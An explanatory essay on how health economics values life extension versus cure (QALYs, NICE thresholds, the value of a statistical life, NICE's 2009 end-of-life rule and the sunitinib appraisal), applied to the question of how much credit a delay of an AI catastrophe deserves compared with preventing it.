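# How health economics values life extension and cure, and whether it justifies crediting a delay of AI catastrophe

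## QALYs, thresholds and the example used throughout

Health economics studies how to get the most health out of a limited budget. A health service may have to choose, for instance, between a drug that gives many dying patients a few more months and an operation that cures a smaller number. Over the past fifty years, economists and governments have written rules for such choices. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice. Some of them expect AI to kill everyone, and a measure such as a pause in its development might prevent that or only delay it. If a measure only delays an AI catastrophe, how much of the credit for preventing one should it get?

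When a drug gives a dying patient one more year, health economists count that year. They reject both giving the drug full credit for saving the patient's life and giving it none because the patient still dies. The same two answers have some appeal for a delay of AI catastrophe, since everyone who would have died on the original date is still alive the day after, but they all die anyway.

### A life saved is a life extended

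Removing a tumour from a forty-year-old might postpone death by forty years, while a drug given to a dying patient might postpone it by six months. In *Against “Saving Lives”*, Chappell (2015) argues that because death is only ever postponed, talk of saving lives hides how much these postponements can differ, which matters when medicines are scarce. In Chappell's example, a hospital has enough of a drug to treat either Alice, who would then live another twenty years, or both Brian and Cody, who have cancer and would live another five years each. Counting lives favours treating Brian and Cody, but Chappell would treat Alice because she would gain twice as many years as the other two combined.

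Economists had made the point decades earlier. In their *Foreword* to a set of papers on valuing lives, Cook and Vaupel (1976) wrote that delaying the deaths of a hundred terminally ill cancer patients by a year is surely worth less than saving a hundred young people from fatal car accidents. Zeckhauser and Shepard (1976) found a similar contrast in one of those papers, *Where Now for Saving Lives?*, when they simulated the lives of 10,000 men from the age of thirty. Ambulances equipped to restart a stopped heart prolonged 412 lives by an average of 8.3 years. A low-cholesterol diet prolonged only 153, but by an average of 15.6 years, partly because it worked before the first heart attack, while the men rescued by ambulances remained at high risk of another.

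The size of the ambulances' lead over the diet depends on the unit. They do 2.7 times as much good measured in lives saved, but only 1.4 times as much measured in years of life gained. These figures illustrate the point, but nobody should plan heart care on them, because the inputs are fifty years old and the diet's effect was a guess from observational studies.

A cure and a short extension of life are therefore the same kind of good. They differ in how much time the patient gains and the quality of that time, which QALYs combine into a single number.

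### What a QALY is and what NICE will pay for one

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life in full health, or a longer time in worse health that counts as equal to it. Two years at half of full health make one QALY. Economists calculate a person's total by multiplying the time spent in each state of health by a quality weight and adding up the results. The weight is 1 for full health, 0 for death, and below 0 for a state that the public thinks is worse than death.

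Zeckhauser and Shepard, early users of the term QALY, proposed using a gamble to set the weights. A patient with an impairment can either live with it or have an operation that will restore full health or kill immediately. The patient's weight is the chance of success at which the two options look equally good. Someone who would accept at most a 10% risk of death to be rid of the impairment has a weight of 0.9.

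The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which treatments the health service in England must fund, prefers a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, and a scoring table built on the preferences of the UK public turns the answers into a weight. NICE adopted a new table in 2026, and Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warned on behalf of the drug industry's trade body that it could restrict access to some medicines, particularly those that improve quality of life but don't extend life.

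POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, uses the example of an invented patient called Helen, who is 55 and has a long-term illness. Untreated, she will live three years at a weight of 0.61, which makes 1.83 QALYs. With a new treatment, she will live five years at 0.97, which makes 4.85. The treatment therefore adds 3.02 QALYs. Of these, 1.08 come from improving the three years she would have had anyway, and 1.94 from the two extra years.

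Cost per QALY is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs it gives. If Helen's treatment cost £90,000 more than her current care (the price is made up), its cost per QALY would be £90,000 ÷ 3.02, or about £29,800.

NICE compares that figure with a threshold, the highest cost per QALY that it normally accepts. The threshold has been £25,000 to £35,000 since April 2026, up from £20,000 to £30,000. It is a range because NICE's manual (NICE 2022, last revised in March 2026) gives committees no exact cut-off. Below £25,000, the committee normally approves a treatment if it trusts the estimate. Between £25,000 and £35,000, it also has to consider how certain the estimate is, what benefits it leaves out and how the treatment affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, the committee needs a stronger case as the cost rises. Helen's treatment would have been at the top of the old range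 and is near the middle of the new one.

A threshold makes sense because the budget is fixed, so money for Helen comes out of somebody else's care. NICE therefore asks for a treatment's "net health benefit", the QALYs it gives minus the QALYs that the same money would buy at the threshold. At £25,000 per QALY, £90,000 buys 3.6 QALYs, so paying for Helen's treatment loses 0.58 QALYs overall. At £35,000 per QALY, paying for it gains 0.45.

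Even the lower figure may be too generous to new drugs. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* cites an estimate by Claxton, Martin and colleagues, based on 2008/09 data, that the health service gained one QALY for every £12,936 of additional spending. At that rate, £90,000 buys almost seven QALYs for other patients, more than twice what Helen gets. Inflation alone will have raised the cost per QALY since then, but that cost would have to more than double before Helen's treatment broke even.

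The 2026 rise came with a trade agreement in which the United States promised zero tariffs on British medicines, not from research of this kind. In a comment titled *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*, the Office of Health Economics asks whether any evidence supported the new numbers. In the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), ministers call the threshold a matter of public policy and take the power to set it themselves. The practical effect looks modest. NICE already recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, around 70 a year, and expects to add three to five.

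So the threshold is partly a political price. Anyone who borrows it to value something other than a medicine should keep that in mind.

### The example

Suppose everyone alive today would have 40 more years, all in full health, without a catastrophe. If nobody acts, an AI catastrophe kills everyone in 18 months. A delay postpones the catastrophe to 30 months from now, when it still kills everyone. Prevention means it does not happen.

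| | Catastrophe | QALYs left per person | Gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | in 18 months | 1.5 | none |
| Delay | in 30 months | 2.5 | 1 |
| Prevention | never | 40 | 38.5 |

The credit for the delay is 1 ÷ 38.5, or 2.6%, of the benefit of prevention. A delay would have to last a little over 19 years for its credit to equal half that benefit.

The 40 years come from Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which subtracts a median age of a little over 30 from a global life expectancy of roughly 73 and rounds. Lewis (2018), *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, similarly subtracts a mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5 to get 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years lost if everyone died tomorrow. With Lewis's figure, prevention gives 31 QALYs and the delay's credit is 3.2%. Both subtractions are crude (Lewis calls his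 own naive), because a person of 38 has already survived childhood and can expect to live past the average age at death. Still, the credit stays close to a few per cent for any reasonable number of remaining years.

The delay's value relative to prevention varies a good deal from person to person, which the average doesn't show. A 90-year-old with three years to live gains 1 QALY from the delay and 1.5 from prevention, so the delay is worth two thirds as much as prevention. For a child with 70 years ahead, it is worth about 1.5% as much.

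Assuming full health for 40 years is also unrealistic, but fairly harmless. If every year had a weight of 0.8, the delay would give 0.8 QALYs and prevention 30.8, and the share would still be 2.6%. The share would change only if the extra year differed in quality from the later ones. People's health declines with age, which would raise the delay's share somewhat, but a year spent waiting for the catastrophe might be a bad one, which would lower it.

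The QALY itself rests on a stronger assumption, that years add up. In Zeckhauser and Shepard's model, the rate at which a person would trade healthy time at thirty for healthy time at fifty does not depend on how much healthy time they already have. In the example, the first extra year is therefore worth the same as the thirty-eighth, though somebody with 18 months left may not value them equally. NICE makes this assumption by default but accepts evidence that it fails for a particular treatment.

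These figures count only people alive today, so they exclude anyone born later, even during the delay. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, and both Bostrom and Lewis adopt it for their calculations. If the figures included all future generations, preventing the catastrophe would be worth so much more that the value of a twelve-month delay, as a share of the value of prevention, would be close to zero.

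Two further assumptions keep the arithmetic short. The catastrophe is certain, which no real forecast can be, and nobody uses the extra twelve months to find a way to avert it. Later sections drop the first assumption when NICE's severity rule makes the odds matter, and the second when they discuss treatments that keep a patient alive until a cure arrives.

### Two comparisons

The 2.6% measures how a delay compares with full prevention, which a funder needs to know when choosing between a project that might postpone the catastrophe and one that might prevent it. It doesn't help a funder choose between the delay and malaria nets or a cancer drug. That funder needs to compare how many QALYs each option gives for the same money or effort.

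*How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the second comparison. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) The post starts from an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that another $300 million would save about 30,000 lives, which the post converts to roughly 50 cents per day of life. If AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, delaying it by one day yields an expected tenth of a day of life for each of ten billion people, or a billion days in all. At 50 cents a day, that is worth about half a billion dollars. The post offers this as a rough order of magnitude, and it rounds the population up, but its method is the right one for a donor. The calculation does not use the value of preventing the catastrophe.

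NICE's threshold can also be applied to the example, up to a point. The delay gives one QALY to each of eight billion people, which at £25,000 per QALY comes to £200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay that, and the threshold is meant for pricing small changes to a fixed budget. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of causing the delay is a more ordinary purchase. It gives 8,000 QALYs on average, worth £200 million to a payer who applied NICE's threshold to everyone on Earth. A project with the same chance of preventing the catastrophe gives 308,000 QALYs on average, worth £7.7 billion.

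A higher price per QALY changes only the second comparison. POST reports that the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending values a QALY at £70,000, a figure meant to reflect its value to society rather than what the health budget can afford. At that price, the project that might delay the catastrophe is worth £560 million, which compares much better with anything whose value is already fixed in pounds. The value of the project that might prevent the catastrophe rises in the same proportion, so the delay project is still worth 2.6% as much.

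Rules that favour certain patients can work in the same way. NICE's end-of-life rule, in force from 2009 to 2022, gave extra weight to life-extending treatments for patients expected to die soon. Suppose a similar rule doubled the weight of every QALY gained by people with 18 months to live, which in the example is everyone. The delay would then count for 2 QALYs per person, doubling its value relative to a drug for patients who are in no such danger. But prevention helps the same people, so its value would also double, to 77 QALYs per person, and the delay would still be worth 2.6% as much as prevention (2 ÷ 77).

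A rule raises the delay's share of the credit for prevention only if it values the first extra year more than later years. Discounting does this by counting later benefits for less than earlier ones, but giving extra weight to dying patients regardless of how much they gain does not.

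## Counting deaths avoided, years gained or healthy years gained

The delay's 2.6% credit comes from counting years gained. Campaigners for a pause in AI development might prefer to count lives, since "this could save eight billion lives" is more persuasive than "this could give everyone another year". Governments also count lives when they regulate power stations and car safety, and they assign a monetary value to each life.

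### Deaths avoided

The value of a statistical life is the sum a government counts for each expected death avoided. Economists derive it from what people pay, or give up in wages, to reduce small risks. Suppose each of 10,000 workers accepts $1,200 a year less for a job whose yearly risk of a fatal accident is lower by one in 10,000. Together they give up $12 million a year, and on average one fewer of them dies each year. The value of a statistical life is then $12 million, although nobody has put a price on any particular person's life.

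US agencies generally value each death avoided at an average of $10 million to $12 million, whatever the person's age, as Kniesner and Viscusi explain in *A Tale of the Tails* (2024). At these values, small reductions in AI risk are worth a great deal. A measure that lowered the chance of a catastrophe killing all 330 million Americans by one in a million would avoid 330 deaths on average, worth about $4 billion at $12 million each. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a similar calculation. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than annual US GDP per person.

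Both calculations assume that people who escape the catastrophe go on to live a normal span. The price comes from wage data that rest on the same assumption. A 40-year-old who avoids a fatal fall at work can expect to live about 39 more years, but the delay gives people only one more year.

An analyst who counts deaths can hide that difference or exaggerate it by choosing when the count stops. In the example, the delay moves the catastrophe from month 18 to month 30, so there are eight billion fewer deaths in the second year and eight billion more in the third. Over two years, the delay avoids all eight billion deaths, as prevention does, but over five years it avoids none.

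Kniesner and Viscusi would not use the full price here. For people with very little time left, such as terminally ill patients who might get a new drug, they recommend a value per year of life:

value of a life year = r × V ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

V is the value of a statistical life, L the number of years the person has left, and r the yearly discount rate. With V at $12 million, L at 40 and r at 3%, a year is worth about $519,000. Dividing $12 million by 40 would give $300,000. The formula gives a higher figure because it discounts later years, so each year must be worth more for the total to reach $12 million.

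Kniesner and Viscusi's own average value for a year of life, from data on wages and fatal accidents, is $516,000. If the one-in-a-million measure only delayed the catastrophe by a year, it would be worth 330 × $516,000, or about $170 million, which is 4.3% of the $4 billion that prevention would be worth. This share is somewhat higher than the 2.6% in the example because discounting at 3% gives the nearest year more weight than later years.

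The value of a year varies with age. In Kniesner and Viscusi's reported estimates, it peaks at $686,000 for workers aged 54 and is higher at 62 than at 39. Perhaps people value each year more when they have fewer left, which would strengthen the case for a delay. But income also changes with age, and the data cover workers only up to 62, hardly any of whom can have expected to die within 18 months.

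Jones also counts years. In the main version of the model, the catastrophe would strike in ten years. A typical 40-year-old with 40 years ahead would then have 30 left, so Jones cuts the value of that life from $10 million to $7.5 million. By the same method, prevention in the example is worth $9.6 million per person ($10 million × 38.5 ÷ 40) and the delay is worth $250,000, again 2.6% of the value of prevention.

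An argument for a delay should therefore not use Jones's headline results unchanged. Under the main assumptions, including a 1% risk of extinction, optimal spending on reducing the risk is 15.8% of national income each year, and the average across many simulations is above 8%. These figures ignore future generations. But spending in the model lowers the probability that a one-time catastrophe happens at all, and anyone who survives it lives out the rest of their life. The model does not include spending to postpone the catastrophe.

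### The senior discount

If we count years gained, saving a 75-year-old is worth less than saving a 40-year-old. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) learned how unpopular that conclusion is when it analysed the Clear Skies initiative, a 2002–2003 plan to reduce pollution from power plants. According to Kniesner and Viscusi, 76% of the deaths the plan was expected to avoid were among people over 65.

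The agency's main analysis valued all lives equally. Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003) reports that an alternative analysis valued a life at $3.7 million for younger people and $2.3 million for people over 70. Opponents called the difference of about 37% the "senior death discount". The Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* describes a small protest at which some demonstrators wore stickers advertising a 37% senior discount. On 7 May 2003, EPA head Christie Whitman announced that the agency would stop using age-adjusted analysis in its decisions, and said its scientific experts had never reviewed the method.

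Critics pointed out that the plan's benefits were $93 billion in the main analysis and only $11 billion in the alternative. Most of that gap must come from other differences between the two analyses, because the discount, which takes 37% off the value of 76% of the deaths, would lower the total by only 28%, to about $67 billion.

But the evidence for the 37% discount was weak. It came from a British survey that asked people what they would pay for safety, and Kniesner and Viscusi object that incomes, pensions and health insurance differ between Britain and the United States. The survey also produced a range of estimates, some not statistically significant. American wage data fit neither the discount nor a simple count of years. In those data, the value of a statistical life is $6.1 million for 18-year-olds, peaks at $14.3 million at age 46, and falls to $9.4 million at 62. If people paid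 for safety in proportion to the years they had left, the value would be highest for the 18-year-olds.

Valuing lives in proportion to the years remaining would also have required a much bigger discount than the one that caused the protests. A 75-year-old American can expect 11.6 more years, 30% of what a 40-year-old can expect, so the discount would have been 70%. The EPA later did something close to this, with little of the earlier uproar, in its 2023 estimate of the damage from greenhouse gases. It multiplied remaining life expectancy by a fixed amount per year, which Kniesner and Viscusi calculate was about $326,000. That makes a life worth $12.6 million at 40 and $2.8 million at 80. They consider the yearly amount too low, because the agency calculated it by dividing by remaining years without discounting them.

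The protesters complained that the government ranked some people below others. Choosing between delaying a catastrophe and preventing it involves much less ranking, since both help everyone alive. The delay gives a 75-year-old and a ten-year-old the same extra year. Someone who rejects any senior discount can still accept that one more year is less than the rest of one's life, and count years when comparing a delay with prevention.

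### Years gained

Medical trials usually report how many deaths or heart attacks a drug prevented during the trial. Kristensen and colleagues (2015) instead estimated how long statins, which lower cholesterol, postpone death. According to the doctors' magazine Pulse, they used 11 randomised trials that had followed patients for two to six years and had published survival curves for deaths from any cause. Statins postponed death by a median of 3.2 days in the six trials of people without known heart disease and 4.1 days in the five trials of people who already had it.

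A survival curve plots the share of patients still alive at each moment, and the area between the curves for the drug and the placebo is the average extra time alive. Suppose a drug prevents ten deaths per thousand patients over five years, and the gap between the curves widens steadily from zero to 1%. The area is a triangle, ½ × 5 years × 1% = 0.025 years, so the same trial result can be reported as ten deaths prevented per thousand patients or as an average gain of about nine days per patient.

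Nine days sounds negligible partly because it is an average over a thousand people, most of whom would have survived the five years anyway. If the total time gained is divided among only the ten people the drug kept alive, each gains 2.5 years. The calculation also leaves out any time gained after the trial ended. If those ten people lived for another ten years, the average gain would rise from nine days to about 46.

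Kristensen and colleagues say that the small gain they found covers only the time the trials ran. They concluded that doctors should not press statins on patients who suffer from side effects or have little time left to live, which seems reasonable. But it would be a mistake to tell a healthy 50-year-old that decades of statins will add three days to their life, because the trials ended long before most of the benefit could appear.

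Stopping the count early understates the benefit of statins, but it makes a delay look better compared with prevention. The table shows the example with different cut-offs.

| Count stops after | Deaths avoided by the delay | Deaths avoided by prevention | Years gained per person, delay | Years gained per person, prevention | Delay's share of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | all | all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
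| 5 years | none | all | 1 | 3.5 | 29% |
| 10 years | none | all | 1 | 8.5 | 12% |
| 40 years | none | none | 1 | 38.5 | 2.6% |

In the last row even prevention avoids no deaths, because by then everyone in the example has died of something else. Counting years gained has a natural stopping point, when everyone has died, but counting deaths avoided does not.

### How the wording changes people's answers

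People respond very differently to a prevented event and a postponed one, even when the two descriptions summarise the same trial. Halvorsen, Kristiansen and Selmer (2004) presented a randomised experiment on this in *Communicating the Benefits of Risk Reducing Interventions*, and published it in full in 2007. They posted a questionnaire to 1,754 Norwegians who had attended a general health survey, asking whether they would take a drug against heart attacks. Each person read one of three descriptions, assigned at random. Another 1,000 people answered the same kind of question about a drug against hip fractures.

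| Description of five years' treatment | Would take the drug |
|---|---|
| One heart attack avoided for every 13 patients treated | 93% |
| Heart attack postponed by 8 months for one patient in four, no benefit for the rest | 82% |
| Heart attack postponed by 2 months for every patient | 69% |
| One hip fracture avoided for every 57 patients treated | 74% |
| Hip fracture postponed by 16 months for 3 patients in 100, no benefit for the rest | 56% |
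| Hip fracture postponed by 16 days for every patient | 34% |

Eight months for a quarter of the patients is the same on average as two months for all of them, but people's answers differed by 13 percentage points. According to I.M. Matters' *One intervention, many ways to explain risks* (2008), Halvorsen had wondered whether most people would choose the certain benefit. They preferred the chance of a larger benefit, and preferred outright avoidance to both.

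Halvorsen and colleagues offer several explanations. People may really prefer a large but uncertain benefit to a small certain one. They may also react to the words "avoided" and "postponed" while ignoring the probabilities, or they may not have understood the description they read, which 40% reported finding difficult. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In another survey, which varied only the length of the postponement, 39% would take a drug that delayed a heart attack by a month and 73% would take one that delayed it by eight years, so a 96-fold increase in the benefit less than doubled the share who would take the drug.

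A heart attack can literally be avoided, because the patient may die of something else before it would have come, but a death can only be postponed. A person who hears that a delay would "save eight billion lives" will probably think of the first description in each half of the table. The delay in the example is closer to the last description, in which everybody gets the same small postponement. If the hip fracture figures applied here, using the first description instead of the last would more than double support.

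### Healthy years and the disability objection

QALYs weight each year of life by its quality. Suppose a drug gives two patients ten more years each, one in full health and one with a lasting disability that has a quality weight of 0.7. The first gains 10 QALYs and the second 7. At £25,000 per QALY, a health service would pay up to £250,000 for the first patient's ten years and only £175,000 for the second's. Disability groups have fought this result for decades.

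The National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, objected in a 2019 report that QALYs assign a lower value to treatments that extend the lives of disabled and chronically ill people. It sees this as part of a longer history of doctors, legislators and economists undervaluing those lives. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a private US body that judges whether drug prices are reasonable, replied that the report misrepresented health economics. It argued that patients need to know whether a treatment improves their quality of life, and that ignoring quality of life means ignoring what patients say about living with an illness.

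Ma, Neumann and colleagues, in *Do Quality-Adjusted Life-Year-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses Discriminate Against Disabled Patients?*, looked at how often disabled patients lose out in practice. They examined 11 published analyses with results for disabled and non-disabled patients. In nine, the disabled group did better, because treatment gained them more QALYs, cost less per QALY, or was both cheaper and more effective. One reason is that people in poor health have more room to improve. A drug that raises someone's quality-of-life weight from 0.5 to 0.8 gives three times as many QALYs a year as one that raises it from 0.9 to 1.

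This is a good answer to the charge that QALYs always work against disabled people. But it doesn't help with a treatment that extends life without improving the disability, because every added year then gets the lower weight and no gain in quality of life offsets it. A delay of catastrophe is that kind of treatment, so a disabled person's extra year before the catastrophe counts for less in QALYs than a non-disabled neighbour's.

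This matters when a funder compares the delay with a cancer drug or a migraine treatment, but it hardly matters when the alternative is prevention.

### What US law forbids

American law partly reflects the objection. Section 1182 of the Social Security Act, reproduced in FindLaw's *Limitations on certain uses of comparative clinical effectiveness research*, bars Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, from using a QALY threshold to decide what to cover or how much to pay. It also bars a federally backed research institute from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to recommend treatments.

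The Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024) goes further. It bars organisations that receive money from the federal health department from denying or limiting services by using a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". The wording refers specifically to life extension, where counting healthy years does put disabled people at a disadvantage.

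Congress has considered keeping QALYs out of coverage decisions in all federal health programmes, including Medicaid and care for veterans. The Washington Examiner's *House votes to ban use of ‘quality-adjusted life years’* reported that a bill to do this passed the House of Representatives by 211 votes to 208 in February 2024. The bill did not become law. A successor went to committee on 10 June 2025 and had not moved by June 2026, according to CongressDocket's page on the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*.

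QALYs may still affect American prices indirectly. In March 2026, the Partnership to Improve Patient Care, a campaign group, complained about GLOBE, a proposed Medicare pricing model that refers to what other countries pay (PIPC, 2026). Of the 19 countries on GLOBE's list, 18 refer to QALYs in their own assessments.

One American rule addresses a situation close to that of people facing a catastrophe. The law on Medicare drug price negotiation, as quoted in a letter to regulators from the kidney patients' association AAKP, forbids officials to use research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending anyone else's. In the example, where everyone has 18 months to live, such a rule would protect the value of the extra year, but it would not make one year equal to forty. Section 1182 itself allows Medicare to compare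 how far alternative treatments extend a patient's life.

### Equal value of life years gained

ICER responded to the objection by publishing a second measure alongside the QALY, the "equal value of life years gained". It gives every added year the same weight, whatever the patient's health, and still counts improvements in quality of life during the years the patient would have lived anyway.

Without treatment, Helen, the invented patient from the first section, lives three years at a weight of 0.61. Suppose a drug gives her two more years but leaves her health unchanged. She gains 2 × 0.61 = 1.22 QALYs. If each added year counts as 1 regardless of her health, she gains 2, the same as a patient who lives two more years in full health.

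However, the measure gives a good added year the same score as a bad one. Suppose a second drug also gives Helen two more years and raises her weight to 0.97 for those two years only. This drug is clearly better, but its score is also 2. PIPC makes this criticism, although it opposes QALYs as well. *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021), a paper from the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF), argues that using QALYs is still unlawful when analysts report the new measure alongside them.

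In the example, everyone is in full health, so QALYs and equal value of life years gained give the same result. Suppose instead that people knew what was coming and dread lowered the quality weight of the extra year to 0.5. In QALYs, the delay's credit would fall to 1.3% of the credit for prevention (0.5 ÷ 38.5), while under equal value of life years gained it would stay at 2.6%. The latter measure has a good purpose, which is to stop payers from valuing a disabled person's life less, but it is a poor tool for deciding whether a year of dread is worth funding.

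### NICE's new quality weights

England still uses the QALY but has changed the weights used to calculate it. The older version of the EQ-5D, the health questionnaire NICE uses, offers three answers for each aspect of health, and its weights come from data collected in the early 1990s. A newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, offers five answers, but until 2026 NICE had no UK weights for it that it trusted, so analysts had to convert the answers to the old scale. In April 2026 NICE consulted on new weights from a survey of the public, and then adopted them.

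As a test, NICE commissioned researchers to recalculate 39 of its past decisions, from appraisals that appeared between 2016 and August 2024. NICE gives these medians:

| Type of drug | Results | Change in QALYs gained | Change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Non-cancer drugs that lengthen life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Non-cancer drugs that do not lengthen life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

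The pattern makes sense if the new weights are higher for people in poor health, which would fit the finding that total QALYs rose in every appraisal, both with the new drug and without it. To use invented numbers, if the weight for an illness rises from 0.5 to 0.65, a drug that adds a year of life with the illness gains 0.65 QALYs instead of 0.5. But a drug that restores full health for a year without lengthening life gains 0.35 instead of 0.5.

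The 59% comes from 11 results, for conditions such as migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis, and NICE warns against applying it to every treatment that improves quality of life. Most of these drugs already gave very small QALY gains, so a modest price cut could offset much of the increase. NICE expects no significant loss of access, based partly on confidential price data that outsiders cannot check. Its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) accepts that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out. Under the plan in that update, the new weights apply only to evaluations that begin after the revised manuals are published, and NICE will not reopen an old decision solely because of them.

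On these medians, the new weights make a year of cost-effective life extension for cancer patients about 1.8 times as attractive, relative to drugs that only relieve symptoms, as it was under the old weights. A delay, like prevention, would benefit similarly if the people it helped were in imperfect health.

The new weights also slightly weaken the disability objection. An added year with the invented illness above now counts for about two thirds as much as a year in full health, up from half.

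### What "lives saved" can mean for a delay

Years gained, counted to the end of everyone's life, are the best measure for a claim about a delay. A funder needs quality weights to compare the delay with a migraine drug, which improves life without lengthening it. When comparing a delay of catastrophe with its prevention, the weights mostly cancel out, and including them raises an unnecessary argument about disability.

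A campaigner who wants to count lives can convert the years. A one-year delay for eight billion people gives eight billion years. Prevention gives each person 38.5 years, so the delay gives as many years as saving 208 million people outright (8 billion ÷ 38.5). That is still an enormous good, and a campaigner could defend the figure even after the delayed catastrophe had happened. The claim "eight billion lives saved" would be true only during the twelve months of delay, because the catastrophe would still happen in the thirtieth month.

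## NICE's end-of-life rule, 2009 to 2022

A year of life normally counts the same in QALYs whether the person has one year left or fifty, but NICE's end-of-life rule made an exception for patients close to death. The delay in the example gives 12 more months to people with only 18 left, so a campaigner looking for official support would naturally start with this rule.

### The dispute over kidney cancer drugs

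In the years before 2008, companies developed several drugs for advanced kidney cancer that could give some patients a few more months of life but not cure them. NICE decided to wait until all of them were on sale and assess them together. *A Terrible Beauty* (Timmins, Rawlins and Appleby, 2016) recounts that NICE then took nearly two years to start appraising sunitinib, the first to arrive. Rawlins, who chaired NICE at the time, calls this a mistake.

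Meanwhile, the National Health Service (NHS) was reluctant to pay for the drugs. Some patients bought them privately and then learned that they had to pay for the rest of their cancer care too, because the NHS did not let patients mix public and private treatment within one course. Newspapers ran stories about people selling their homes to pay for treatment. Letting patients "top up" their NHS care would have solved the problem, but opponents feared that richer patients would then get better care in the NHS than poorer ones.

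In June 2008, after resisting for months, the health secretary, Alan Johnson, asked Mike Richards, the government's clinical director for cancer, to review the policy. During the review, NICE provisionally refused four kidney cancer drugs, and patients picketed NICE.

In *Improving access to medicines for NHS patients*, Richards (2008) concluded that patients should be able to buy extra drugs without losing their NHS care, as long as they received the private treatment separately. But he wanted few people to need that option, so he asked the health department to work with NICE on affordable ways to provide drugs that were used near the end of life and failed the usual cost test. He cited "a common perception" that such tests undervalue support for people who are dying.

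The UK government published his report on 4 November 2008 and accepted its recommendations. NICE proposed the end-of-life rule the same month, and committees began using it on 5 January 2009.

### What the rule required

NICE's *Appraising life-extending, end of life treatments* (2009) set three conditions for treatments that cost more than £30,000 per QALY, then the top of the normal range. Patients had to have a short life expectancy, normally less than 24 months. The treatment had to extend life, normally by at least three months, compared with what the NHS already offered. The third condition, which NICE dropped in 2016, was that the treatment be for a small patient population. The draft had set the limit at about 7,000 new patients a year, but the final text gave no number. Committees also had to be satisfied that the evidence of longer survival was robust.

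If a treatment met the conditions, the committee took two steps. It first recalculated the QALYs as if patients spent the added time at the full quality of life of a healthy person of the same age. This removed the penalty for living those months with cancer. The committee then asked how much extra weight the QALYs would need for the treatment to come within the normal threshold:

weight needed = cost per QALY ÷ £30,000

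A drug at £60,000 per QALY, for instance, needs a weight of 2. The committee had to judge whether the benefit deserved that much.

NICE's 2009 text set no maximum weight. According to *Are life-extending treatments for terminal illnesses a special case?*, a limit of £50,000 per QALY emerged over time, which implies a maximum weight of 1.67 relative to £30,000 per QALY. *Extending life for people with a terminal illness* describes Longson and Littlejohns's review of committee decisions, which found that the recommendations implied a similar weight of about 1.7.

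Multiplying a drug's QALYs by 1.7 and raising its threshold to £50,000 lead to the same decisions, but they rest on different claims. In *Assessing technologies at the end of life*, a review for NICE's Decision Support Unit, Dixon, Longworth and Wailoo (2009) point out that the threshold is supposed to represent what other patients lose when the NHS pays for something new. Those patients lose just as much if the person who benefits is dying. A higher threshold therefore makes sense only if the dying patient's extra time is worth more.

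### Sunitinib

Sunitinib was an early test of the rule. In the main trial, median survival was 26.4 months for the 375 people who took sunitinib and 21.8 months for the 375 who took interferon alfa, the standard treatment. NICE's *Sunitinib for the first-line treatment of advanced and/or metastatic renal cell carcinoma* (2009) gives several estimates of the cost per QALY, which can be used to calculate the weight needed.

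| Survival figures | Model | Cost per QALY | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trial | Independent academics | £105,000 | 3.5 |
| Whole trial | Pfizer, the manufacturer | £72,000 | 2.4 |
| Committee's compromise | Independent academics | £54,400 | 1.8 |
| Committee's compromise | Pfizer | £49,300 | 1.6 |
| Only patients with no later drug treatment | Pfizer | £29,400 | none |

The estimates differ so much because many people in the trial later took other drugs. British patients could not expect to get those drugs, so the trial probably overstated how long they would live on interferon alone. To account for this, Pfizer excluded everyone who had taken a later drug, which widened the gap in median survival from under five months to 14 months.

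The committee did not believe that gap. Pfizer had chosen the group after the trial and dropped about half of the participants. Survival with sunitinib also rose when Pfizer removed people who had received additional treatment, though one would expect it to fall if that treatment helped.

As a compromise, the committee took survival with sunitinib from the whole trial and survival with interferon from Pfizer's smaller group. That gave averages of about 37 and 27 months. The committee also thought the models understated the drug's effect on quality of life, and accepted that the true cost per QALY could be below £50,000.

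The academics' model gave patients a quality weight of 0.78 before their cancer progressed and 0.70 afterwards. With those weights, the ten extra months and the slower progression amount to roughly 0.64 QALYs per patient, before discounting. At £49,300 per QALY, the extra cost is about £30,000 per patient.

Most of the rule's effect came from the extra weight given to QALYs. Counting the added months at full quality would not have been enough to get sunitinib approved. Even with a quality weight of 1 for those ten months, which is generous because few people at the patients' average age are in perfect health, the gain would be about 0.89 QALYs and the cost per QALY about £35,000. Dixon and colleagues say that in their limited experience, counting the months at full quality made little difference to the results.

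About 4,000 people in England and Wales had advanced kidney cancer, which the committee considered few enough, and sunitinib's ten-month survival gain was well over the three months required. It was less clear whether patients' life expectancy was short enough. The committee judged that patients on interferon were unlikely to live longer than 24 months, although its own compromise estimate gave them an average of 27.

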